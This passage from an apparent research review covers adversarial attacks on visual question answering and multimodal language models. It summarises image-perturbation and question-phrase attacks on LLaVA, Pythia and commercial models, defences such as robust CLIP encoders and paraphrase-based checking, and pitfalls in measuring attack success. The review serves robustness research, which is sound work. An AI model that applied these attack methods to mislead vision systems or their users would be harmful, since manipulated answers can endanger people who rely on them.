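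In practice nobody knows the correct description in advance, so Cui and colleagues adapted the idea to work without it. They chose 20 candidate objects for each photograph, asked LLaVA about each one separately with its own description, and took the candidate with the most confident "yes". The text no longer reveals the answer, so correct answers have to come mostly from the image. Accuracy under the normal PGD attack rose from 48.3 to 65.3 percent. Part of that gain comes from having only 20 objects to choose from, which makes the task easier. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the method raised LLaVA's accuracy from 28.1 to 90.6 percent.

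### Attacks through the whole model

An attacker with access to the whole model can do far more damage than these experiments suggest. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* attacked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 using gradients from the entire model. On 500 questions from VQA v2, the attack cut accuracy from 75.5 to 26.3 percent with a budget of 8/255. The encoder-only attack had left the larger LLaVA at 64.4 percent with the same budget, although it also ran for fewer steps. A stronger ensemble of attacks, which retries the questions the model still answers correctly using other acceptable answers and higher numerical precision, reduced accuracy to zero.

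LLaVA's zero accuracy under attack is the best evidence in this debate. If the model fell back on its language prior whenever the image became unusable, its accuracy should not drop far below what it could score without an image. Even the question-only model of 2016 got 43 percent on VQA v2. The altered images must therefore have pushed LLaVA towards wrong answers as well as hiding information, including on questions it could probably have guessed. The ensemble is a harsh test because the model fails if any one of several attempts succeeds, but repeated attempts would not help against a model that ignored the image.

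### What the prior blocks and what it lets through

The case for the prior as protection rests on older, classification-style models, on which Xu and colleagues failed to force most nonsense answers. But a person is most likely to notice nonsense answers. Someone who asks about the colour of a traffic light and hears "seven" knows that the model has failed, while someone who hears "green" when the light is red may step into the road. Xu and colleagues forced every plausible false answer in their hand-picked set. Blocking nonsense would be more valuable if a program acted on the answer without a person checking it, but such systems now use generative models, which attackers have made write random word lists in reply to ordinary questions.

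The prior also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. Goyal and colleagues tested MCB and a question-only model, both trained on the original VQA data, on the balanced data. MCB's accuracy fell from 60.4 to 54.2 percent and the question-only model's from 48.2 to 41.4 percent. When they trained MCB on a balanced set of about the original size, its accuracy rose to 56.1 percent, so at least some of the errors came from what it had learned and not from harder photographs. The balanced data probably understate the problem. For 22 percent of questions, the people choosing the photographs could not find a suitable second one, and these are the questions for which a prior is strongest. A typical case was "What color is the banana?", where they needed a banana that wasn't yellow.

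Current models still make this kind of error, as ViSiP-Bench showed with rare but possible scenes. A stronger prior would make it harder for an attack on a photograph of an ordinary scene to change an ordinary answer. But it would also cause more mistakes on genuine photographs of unusual scenes, and it would help any attacker who wants the model to give the expected answer.

### Altered questions

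The argument that a prior protects the model assumes that the attacker can change only the image. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, changed the question instead. He measured how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer. Words with little content, such as "what", "many" and "how", often contributed a lot. He then built natural-sounding phrases from these words and added them to questions from VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people.

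The phrases don't change what a question means, but putting "in not many words" before a question about the colour of a fruit changed the model's answer from "yellow" to "1". Halbe attributes this to the word "many", which presumably made the question look like one about quantity. A number for a colour question is the kind of answer that image attacks on MCB and N2NMN almost never produced. The prior depends on the question, so anyone who can edit the question can use the prior to make the model answer wrongly.

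His strongest phrase, "in not many words what is the answer to", cut the accuracy of the model Pythia from 53 to 38.2 percent. Pythia scored 35.4 percent with an empty question, so once the phrase was added, the real question barely improved its accuracy. The phrase also raised the share of questions that Pythia labelled unanswerable from 58 to 97 percent. "Unanswerable" is a common correct answer in VizWiz, so Pythia seems to have defaulted to it.

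These attacks are untargeted, and in many applications only the user writes the question. The result is still worrying, because a user could easily add such a phrase without meaning any harm.

### Training against priors

If a language prior blocks some attacks, training that weakens it might make a model easier to attack. Nobody appears to have measured this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested models trained this way on data with shifted answer frequencies, but not on altered images.

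Their method could make a model either easier or harder to attack. It makes the question vector less informative, which could shrink the gap that keeps "seven" below the colours. A model that depends more on the image also gives an attacker more influence through it. But an attacker who wants the model to call green bananas yellow would lose the prior's help.

A fairly small experiment could settle whether a language prior counts as a defence. Researchers could train the attention-based model SAN with and without the penalty, then try to force each version to give three answers about the green bananas: "yellow", "purple" and "seven". GVQA would be a useful third model, because its design might keep the protection against "seven" without the bias towards "yellow".

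### Robustly trained image encoders

A defence that doesn't rest on the prior has to preserve what the model sees. The most direct way is to train the image encoder on attacked images, so that its features change less when the pixels do. Earlier methods such as FARE fine-tuned CLIP's encoder on attacked images but kept its features close to the original ones, so that it would still work with an existing language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* drops that constraint. It takes encoders that had undergone adversarial training on web-scale collections of images and captions, and then trains LLaVA on top of them in the usual way. These are the results on VQA v2, in percent:

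| Image encoder | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | Ensemble attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 75.5 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 0 |
| FARE | 67.1 | 40.9 | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 57.9 | 38.6 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| Adversarial training on web images and captions | 72.4 | 57.8 | 45.3 | 37.6 |

The last encoder scores only about 3 points lower on unaltered images and does best under every attack. The captions seem to matter as well as the amount of data, since the encoder trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs does poorly even without an attack. But the encoders also differ in size and training dataset, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions.

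Training the rest of LLaVA on attacked images as well further raised average accuracy across four VQA datasets under the ensemble attack, from 25.9 to 30.2 percent, but lowered average accuracy on unaltered images from 51.9 to 49.4 percent. With a standard CLIP encoder, the same training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 54.5 to 36.5 percent, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

There is direct evidence that the robust models' visual features change less under attack, and that these models don't merely guess better. For standard CLIP, the similarity between the features of a clean image and its attacked version was 0.53, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For the model with both kinds of training, it was about 0.95, so the language model receives nearly the same visual information with or without the attack.

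The robust models also resisted the targeted attacks that almost always force a chosen caption on LLaVA with standard CLIP. The attacks ran for 10,000 steps on 25 photographs, with three target captions for each, and the robust encoders suppressed them even at 8/255. This is encouraging for defence against targeted attacks in general, but there were only 75 attempts per setting, all on captions, so it remains unclear whether a short, plausible answer such as "green" would be just as hard to force.

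Even with the best encoder, accuracy under the ensemble attack is only 37.6 percent, about half its normal level and below the 43 percent of a question-only model from 2016. The encoder also lowers accuracy on unaltered images in TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, from 42.9 to 39.0 percent. Adversarial training on web-scale data is expensive, though others can then reuse the encoder.

### Checking answers across rephrased questions

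Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, leave the model unchanged and ask it more questions. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who attacked MCB and N2NMN.) PDA stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, and works as follows:

1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites the question in five ways.
2. It breaks each version into three simpler questions about visible facts, such as whether an object is present or where it is.
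3. The model under attack answers all 15 questions about the image.
4. GPT-4.1-mini combines each group of three answers into one, and the five results go to a majority vote.

The idea is that a perturbation made for one question may not mislead the model on all 15. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on VQA v2 under PGD with a budget of 2/255:

| Defence | Unaltered images (%) | Attacked images (%) |
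|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 |
| Paraphrasing and voting only (SemanticSmooth) | 85.0 | 45.2 |
| FARE encoder | 82.8 | 70.3 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 |

PDA kept its advantage at 8/255, where it scored 72 percent, compared with 39 percent without a defence. Paraphrasing and voting alone had almost no effect. Breaking up the question evidently helps, but the second language model may matter just as much. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the second model, one version of the method lowered the accuracy of another attacked model, Ovis2, from 88 percent without a defence to 61 percent.

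Part of PDA's gain may come from the language prior, since GPT-4.1-mini is given the question and could choose a likely answer when the 15 replies disagree. Running the whole procedure without the image would show how much. The prior probably can't explain the whole gain, because 75 percent is far above the question-only scores on VQA v2.

Simple image processing achieved much of the same effect. JPEG compression alone raised accuracy under attack to 68 percent, and compression plus PDA raised it to 77. PDA also slowed the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds per question. The fastest variant of PDA took 5.5 seconds, but in a separate comparison on the smaller LLaVA it raised accuracy under attack only from 47 to 58 percent.

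The more serious doubt is whether PDA would work against an attacker who plans for it. Xu, Luo and Liu tried attacks that averaged over many paraphrases and decompositions, and accuracy stayed between 70 and 74 percent. But the attack that averaged over both did less damage than the one that averaged over decompositions alone, so the search may not have found the best perturbations. Their standard attack was also fairly weak. It reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 39 percent at 8/255, whereas the ensemble attack through the whole model reduced accuracy to zero on the same version of LLaVA.

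*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that other changes to the prompt, such as warning the model about a possible attack or adding random text, brought only marginal gains against that ensemble with a standard encoder. Attention Hijacking is another obvious test for PDA, because its images still made most models output the attacker's text when the question was reworded or replaced.

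## How robustness is measured

Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on one set of targets and less than 8 percent of the time on another, with the same models and the same perturbation budget. A robustness figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as success, which answers the attacker tried to force, how the replies were scored and how strong the attack was. Some of these choices can change which of two models looks more robust.

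### Success rate and adversarial probability

Xu and colleagues conclude that N2NMN is somewhat harder to attack than MCB. Their success rates don't support this. On the 6,000 question-answer pairs of VQA-A, the attack succeeded more often against N2NMN on three of the five source images:

| Source image | Success on MCB (%) | Success on N2NMN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.67 | 94.25 |
| 2 | 94.78 | 94.53 |
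| 3 | 94.97 | 95.57 |
| 4 | 95.02 | 95.80 |
| 5 | 95.15 | 96.15 |

Their conclusion comes mainly from the adversarial probability, which was lower on N2NMN. They plot it as a cumulative distribution. For any probability q on the horizontal axis, the curve's height is the share of attempts that left the target with a probability of q or less. A height of 0.2 at q = 0.7, for example, means that a fifth of the attempts left the target at 70 percent or lower. A lower curve therefore means a more successful attack, and N2NMN's curve lies above MCB's.

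The curve's height at 0.5 is an upper limit on the attack's failure rate. A target with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's answer, but a target at 0.3 may be too.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose 95 of 100 attacks on model A succeed, each giving the target answer a probability of 95 percent, and 96 of 100 attacks on model B succeed, each giving it a probability of 60 percent. B has the higher attack success rate, but its curve is far above A's between 0.6 and 0.95. B is slightly easier to fool if the user sees only the answer, but much safer if the application discards answers with a probability below 80 percent.

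The adversarial probability also depends on when the attack stops. The algorithm runs for at least 50 steps, so a target that becomes the top answer at step 10 keeps gaining probability for another 40 steps, while one that becomes the top answer at step 300 may be barely ahead when the search ends. The probabilities on N2NMN might be lower only because the attacks needed more steps. Running every attack for the same number of steps would remove this effect.

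Another problem with the measure is that generative models give longer texts lower probabilities. If each token in a ten-token text has a probability of 90 percent, the whole text has a probability of only 35 percent, even though a model that always picks the most likely token would write it every time.

### How the choice of targets sets the result

If the test of nonsensical targets on MCB had included an equal number of plausible ones, the attack's success rate would have been about 54 percent instead of 7.8 percent. Neither figure measures the model's general robustness, and the "more than 90 percent" in the paper's abstract applies only to targets that mostly fit their questions.

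The number of attempts can also make a result look more certain than it is, because attempts that share a target tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction gives the equivalent number of independent attempts:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, m is the number of attempts per target, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same target. In VQA-B, each pair worked on every photograph or on none, so ρ is 1 and the 50,000 attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones. The success rate, which was 90 percent, could therefore only have been a multiple of 10 percent. For MCB's rare pairs in VQA-A, the published counts imply a ρ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, which makes 15,000 attempts equivalent to about 3,500 independent ones.

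Whether attack attempts count as independent affects the comparison of MCB with N2NMN. Averaged over the five images, the attack success rate is 0.34 points higher for N2NMN. If all 30,000 attempts on each model were independent, that gap would be almost twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) and could be mistaken for a real effect. If each pair's five attempts count as one, the gap is less than one standard error. It is reasonable to treat the two models as tied on success rate.

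### Scoring the same answer by different rules

N2NMN's answer "military" for the target "navy", which exact match counts as a failure, shows how much the scoring rule matters.

A program can instead measure how similar two texts are. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao used a character-matching score to detect whether a reply had changed. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. This is a reasonable way to detect changes in wording but a poor way to compare meanings. "Military" and "navy" score only 4/12, or 0.33, because the only letters they share in the same order are "a" and "y", while "to right" and "to left" score 0.53 despite their opposite meanings.

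Many recent studies use a language model as the judge but give it quite different instructions. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) counts plurals, spelling variants and clear synonyms as naming the target, but not broader or narrower terms. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge rate similarity from 0 to 1 and counts a targeted attack as successful above 0.5. Liu and Lao's judge sorts replies into four levels, from no trace of the target to the target itself.

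| Scoring rule | "Military" when the target is "navy" |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Failure |
| Matching characters | 0.33 out of 1 |
| Judge that accepts only synonyms (Zhang and colleagues) | Failure |
| Judge with four levels (Liu and Lao) | Partial success |
| Judge that rates similarity (Li and colleagues) | Could go either way |

The results in the last three rows come from applying the published instructions by hand, and a real judge might give different ones. The answer falls on the boundary between two score ranges in the instructions for Li and colleagues' judge: 0.5 to 0.7 for texts on the same subject with missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 for texts that are related but not highly similar.

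Longer texts leave even more room in deciding what counts as a successful attack. For the captioning model DenseCap, Xu and colleagues used METEOR, a word-matching score that also gives credit for synonyms. They counted an attack as successful if any of the model's top five captions scored above 0.15 against the target caption. By this rule, 99.65 percent of the attacks in one set succeeded. When they required the top caption to match the target exactly, attacks succeeded on more than half the photographs for only three of the five target captions.

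Another automatic measure, the CLIP score, compares numerical representations of the two texts. *SGHA-Attack*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026, a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed Attention Hijacking), reports it alongside success rates judged by GPT-4. One attack on BLIP-2 and another on MiniGPT-4 both had an average score of about 0.63, but the first had a targeted success rate of 35 percent and the second 96 percent. The models' scores also differed on unaltered images, at 0.45 for BLIP-2's descriptions and 0.31 for MiniGPT-4's. The score can help to compare attacks on one model, but it is a poor guide to which model is more robust.

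A judge also needs a reference text to compare with each reply. Li and colleagues used the model's own description of the target image for ImageNet photographs and captions written by people for Flickr30K. Targeted success on four commercial models averaged 63.4 percent on ImageNet and 19.1 percent on Flickr30K. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's description may not cover everything in the human captions.

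That explanation fits the fall in targeted success but not untargeted attacks, which succeed when the reply no longer resembles the source's caption. A poorer match with human captions should have made untargeted attacks easier, but their success rate also fell, from 90.6 to 54.9 percent. The choice of images may matter as much as the choice of reference, because Flickr30K consists largely of photographs of people, and a description of the wrong photograph may still match the main subject of the right one.

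### Disrupting an answer and choosing one

Liu and Lao scored disruption and control separately because a single success rate can hide a large gap between the two. They found rates of 66.4 and 0.76 percent.

The disruption rate depends on what counts as a changed reply. The automatic measure counted a reply as changed if its character-level similarity to the original fell below 0.85, which rewording alone can cause. Using a language model to count only substantial changes gave a rate of 46.6 percent. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the rate was 100 percent with the automatic measure and 56 percent with the language model.

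The overall rate of changed replies, 66.4 percent, mostly reflects how often BLIP-2 appeared in the test. BLIP-2 gave a third of the replies, and none of them changed, while 99.5 percent of the other three models' replies did.

The rate of control depends just as much on how control is defined. Of the 50 replies that Liu and Lao counted, 2 contained the target phrase almost word for word, 17 contained something similar, such as "account number" for "card number", and 31 had only a loose thematic link, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was a claim that an election had been stolen. Disruption was about 90 times as common as control by the automatic measure, about 60 times by the judge's, and about 2,200 times if only near-exact matches count as control.

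To check the judge, Liu and Lao compared its injection ratings on 110 pairs of replies with those of the language model Claude Opus 4.7, which they call a human labeller. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The test shows that the two language models mostly agree, but not whether people would agree with either of them.

Stronger black-box attacks also disrupt answers more often than they control them. Li and colleagues made their images using CLIP and two other open models, then showed them to commercial models. Wang, Luo and colleagues used several versions of CLIP. Each cell gives untargeted success followed by targeted success, in percent:

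| Model | Li and colleagues, 16/255 | SGHA-Attack, 8/255 | SGHA-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 / 88.0 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 98.7 / 78.4 | 61 / 20 | 97 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 97.6 / 78.9 | 37 / 8 | 89 / 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.7 / 8.2 | 25 / 3 | 67 / 26 |

In the first column, untargeted attacks on Claude 3.5 succeed on two-thirds of altered images, while targeted attacks succeed on fewer than 10 percent. The gap between the two rates also changes with the perturbation budget. On GPT-4o, untargeted success was three times as common as targeted success at 8/255, but only about 1.2 times as common at 16/255. The SGHA-Attack figures come from only 100 image-text pairs, so each could easily be off by several percentage points. All four models are also well behind current ones.

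A low targeted success rate alone is not evidence of a language prior. A reply can differ from the correct description in many ways but match the target in only a few, so forcing a specific reply would be harder than causing a wrong one even if the model had no prior. These targets were also ordinary descriptions, which suit a request to describe an image. Testing for a prior requires comparing compatible and incompatible targets under the same attack.

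### Why yes-or-no questions can inflate success

Li and colleagues also ran a test with yes-or-no questions. Targeted attacks did better than untargeted ones on three of eight models. On GPT-4o, the rates were 63.4 percent for targeted attacks and 48.9 percent for untargeted ones.

The design of the test can explain this reversal. The altered image was paired with a question about the target image for targeted attacks and about the source image for untargeted attacks. The correct answer was always "yes". If a targeted attack succeeds when the model says "yes", as the description seems to mean, a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100 percent targeted success and zero untargeted success. Asking the same questions about the unaltered images would show how much of the result comes from a tendency to answer "yes".

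Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on a single question. They put four questions to each altered image or video, each in a new conversation, and compared three white-box attacks on Qwen3-VL. Their own attack, TokRA, makes every visual token resemble the token at the same position in a target image. The output-space attack raises the probability of the target's name as the answer to one question about the main object or activity. The third, PA-Attack, is an attack on the image encoder that they adapted to aim at a target. These are the pass rates on 128 videos with a budget of 2/255, in percent:

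| Question | Passes if the model | TokRA | Output-space attack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main object or activity? | names the target | 75.8 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Describe the video in one sentence | describes the target as the main subject | 76.6 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| Does the video contain the target? | says yes | 90.6 | 60.2 | 18.0 |
| Does the video contain the source's subject? | says no | 78.1 | 28.9 | 7.0 |
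| Strict success | passes the first, third and fourth | 63.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

The output-space attack succeeds 60 percent of the time if the model only has to confirm the target, and 6 percent of the time under the strict rule. Confirming the target is easier than naming it because the question already contains the attacker's word. The model can also answer yes while still recognizing the original subject, and it sometimes answers yes by mistake.

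A simple formula corrects for mistaken yeses. If a model would say yes to a share b of the questions anyway, and the attack truly convinces it in a share a of cases, then:

observed yes rate = a + (1 − a)b

PA-Attack at 1/255 gives a rough estimate of b. Under this attack, the model answered yes for 16.4 percent of the videos, although it named the target in only 1.6 percent. With that b, the output-space attack's 60.2 percent gives an a of about 52 percent. If the model had said yes half the time anyway (b = 50 percent), the same result would give an a of only 20 percent.

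The fourth question can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that can no longer recognise anything will answer no when asked whether the original subject is present. At 16/255, PA-Attack made the model answer no to this question in 74 percent of videos but name the target in only 4 percent. Requiring a yes about the target and a no about the original subject rules out models that always give the same answer.

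The strict rule counts some seriously wrong replies as failed attacks. In one example, TokRA altered a film scene to resemble a video of someone peeling a potato. The model described a person peeling something with a knife, but placed the action in the film's outdoor setting. When asked for the main object, it answered "banana", which appears in neither video. On images at 4/255, TokRA met the strict rule in 38 percent of cases. In another 42 percent, the model confirmed the target but failed to name it or still reported the original subject. Zhang and colleagues report these partial replacements separately, which is more informative than either a strict or a loose success rate alone. GPT-5.6 Sol judged all their results, and they did not check its judgements against human ratings.

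### Weak attacks make models look robust

The same study shows how much measured robustness can depend on the choice of attack. On 469 pairs of images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the strict success rate against Qwen3-VL was zero for PA-Attack, about 24 percent for the output-space attack and 72 percent for TokRA. A researcher who tried only PA-Attack could have reported that the model resists targeted attacks completely.

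An attack's success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, and even TokRA's rate is not the highest possible. Qwen3-VL receives four sets of visual tokens, and TokRA aligns all of them with the target. When Zhang and colleagues aligned only three, strict success at 4/255 rose from 38 to 50 percent.

The 24 percent for the output-space attack probably also understates what such attacks can do. Zhang and colleagues optimised each image with only one question and stopped as soon as the target's name became the most likely answer. CroPA and Attention Hijacking, designed to work across questions, might do much better on the other three questions.

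TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within its 500 steps, so Zhang and colleagues left the model out. This was the right decision, because reporting zero success would have made LLaVA look very robust, even though other white-box attacks can make it output captions chosen by the attacker almost every time. A fairer test would combine several attacks, as AutoAttack does.

### Questions that people write to fool models

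Some benchmarks with "adversarial" in their names test models on questions that people wrote to fool a model, rather than on altered images. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, showed people unaltered photographs and asked them to find questions that a leading VQA model answered wrongly. Other people checked that the model was wrong and that the question was valid. The resulting benchmark, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions. Finding each one took an average of about five tries and four minutes. AVQA, another benchmark from 2021, used a similar procedure.

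Benchmarks of human-written questions, like AdVQA, test whether a model can handle hard but legitimate questions, such as the brand of a television or the number of cartoons on a cat's tie. They have no perturbation budget or target answer. A model could do well on them and still fail under a change of 2/255 to the image, or the reverse. VILLA, a model with adversarial training, scored about 72 percent on VQA v2 but only 26 percent on AdVQA. Sheng and colleagues suggest that such training may help against calculated perturbations but not against questions written by people.

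How a benchmark's questions were collected also affects comparisons between models. In one benchmark, people wrote questions to fool a particular model, which scored 10 percent, largely because the benchmark keeps only questions that model got wrong. A copy trained from a different random start scored 27 percent. A model that saw only the questions also scored 27 percent, about the same as most of the models that used the images, and people scored 91 percent.

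### What to report

A robustness result is hard to interpret without seven pieces of information. For the nonsense test on MCB, they are:

| Information | Nonsense test on MCB |
|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | Root-mean-square error of 20 on the 0–255 scale |
| Attacker's access | White-box |
| Target set | 100 question-answer pairs, each tried on five images |
| Compatibility of the targets | All of the wrong type for the question |
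| Scoring rule | Exact match |
| Clean accuracy | 64.7 percent on the VQA benchmark |
| Question-only accuracy | About 48 percent, from a separate blind model |

These details would keep readers from mistaking the 7.8 percent success rate for evidence that MCB resists attacks in general. For a targeted attack, researchers should also report how often the model gives the target answer on the unaltered images, since those cases need no attack.

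Clean and question-only accuracy matter most for untargeted attacks, because together they show how much the image was contributing:

share of the image's contribution lost = (clean − attacked) / (clean − question-only)

A value of 0 means the attack had no effect, 1 means the model did no better than it would without the image, and anything above 1 means it did worse. The value is about 2.3 for the ensemble attack on LLaVA, whose accuracy on VQA v2 is 75.5 percent without an attack and 43 percent when it is given only the question.
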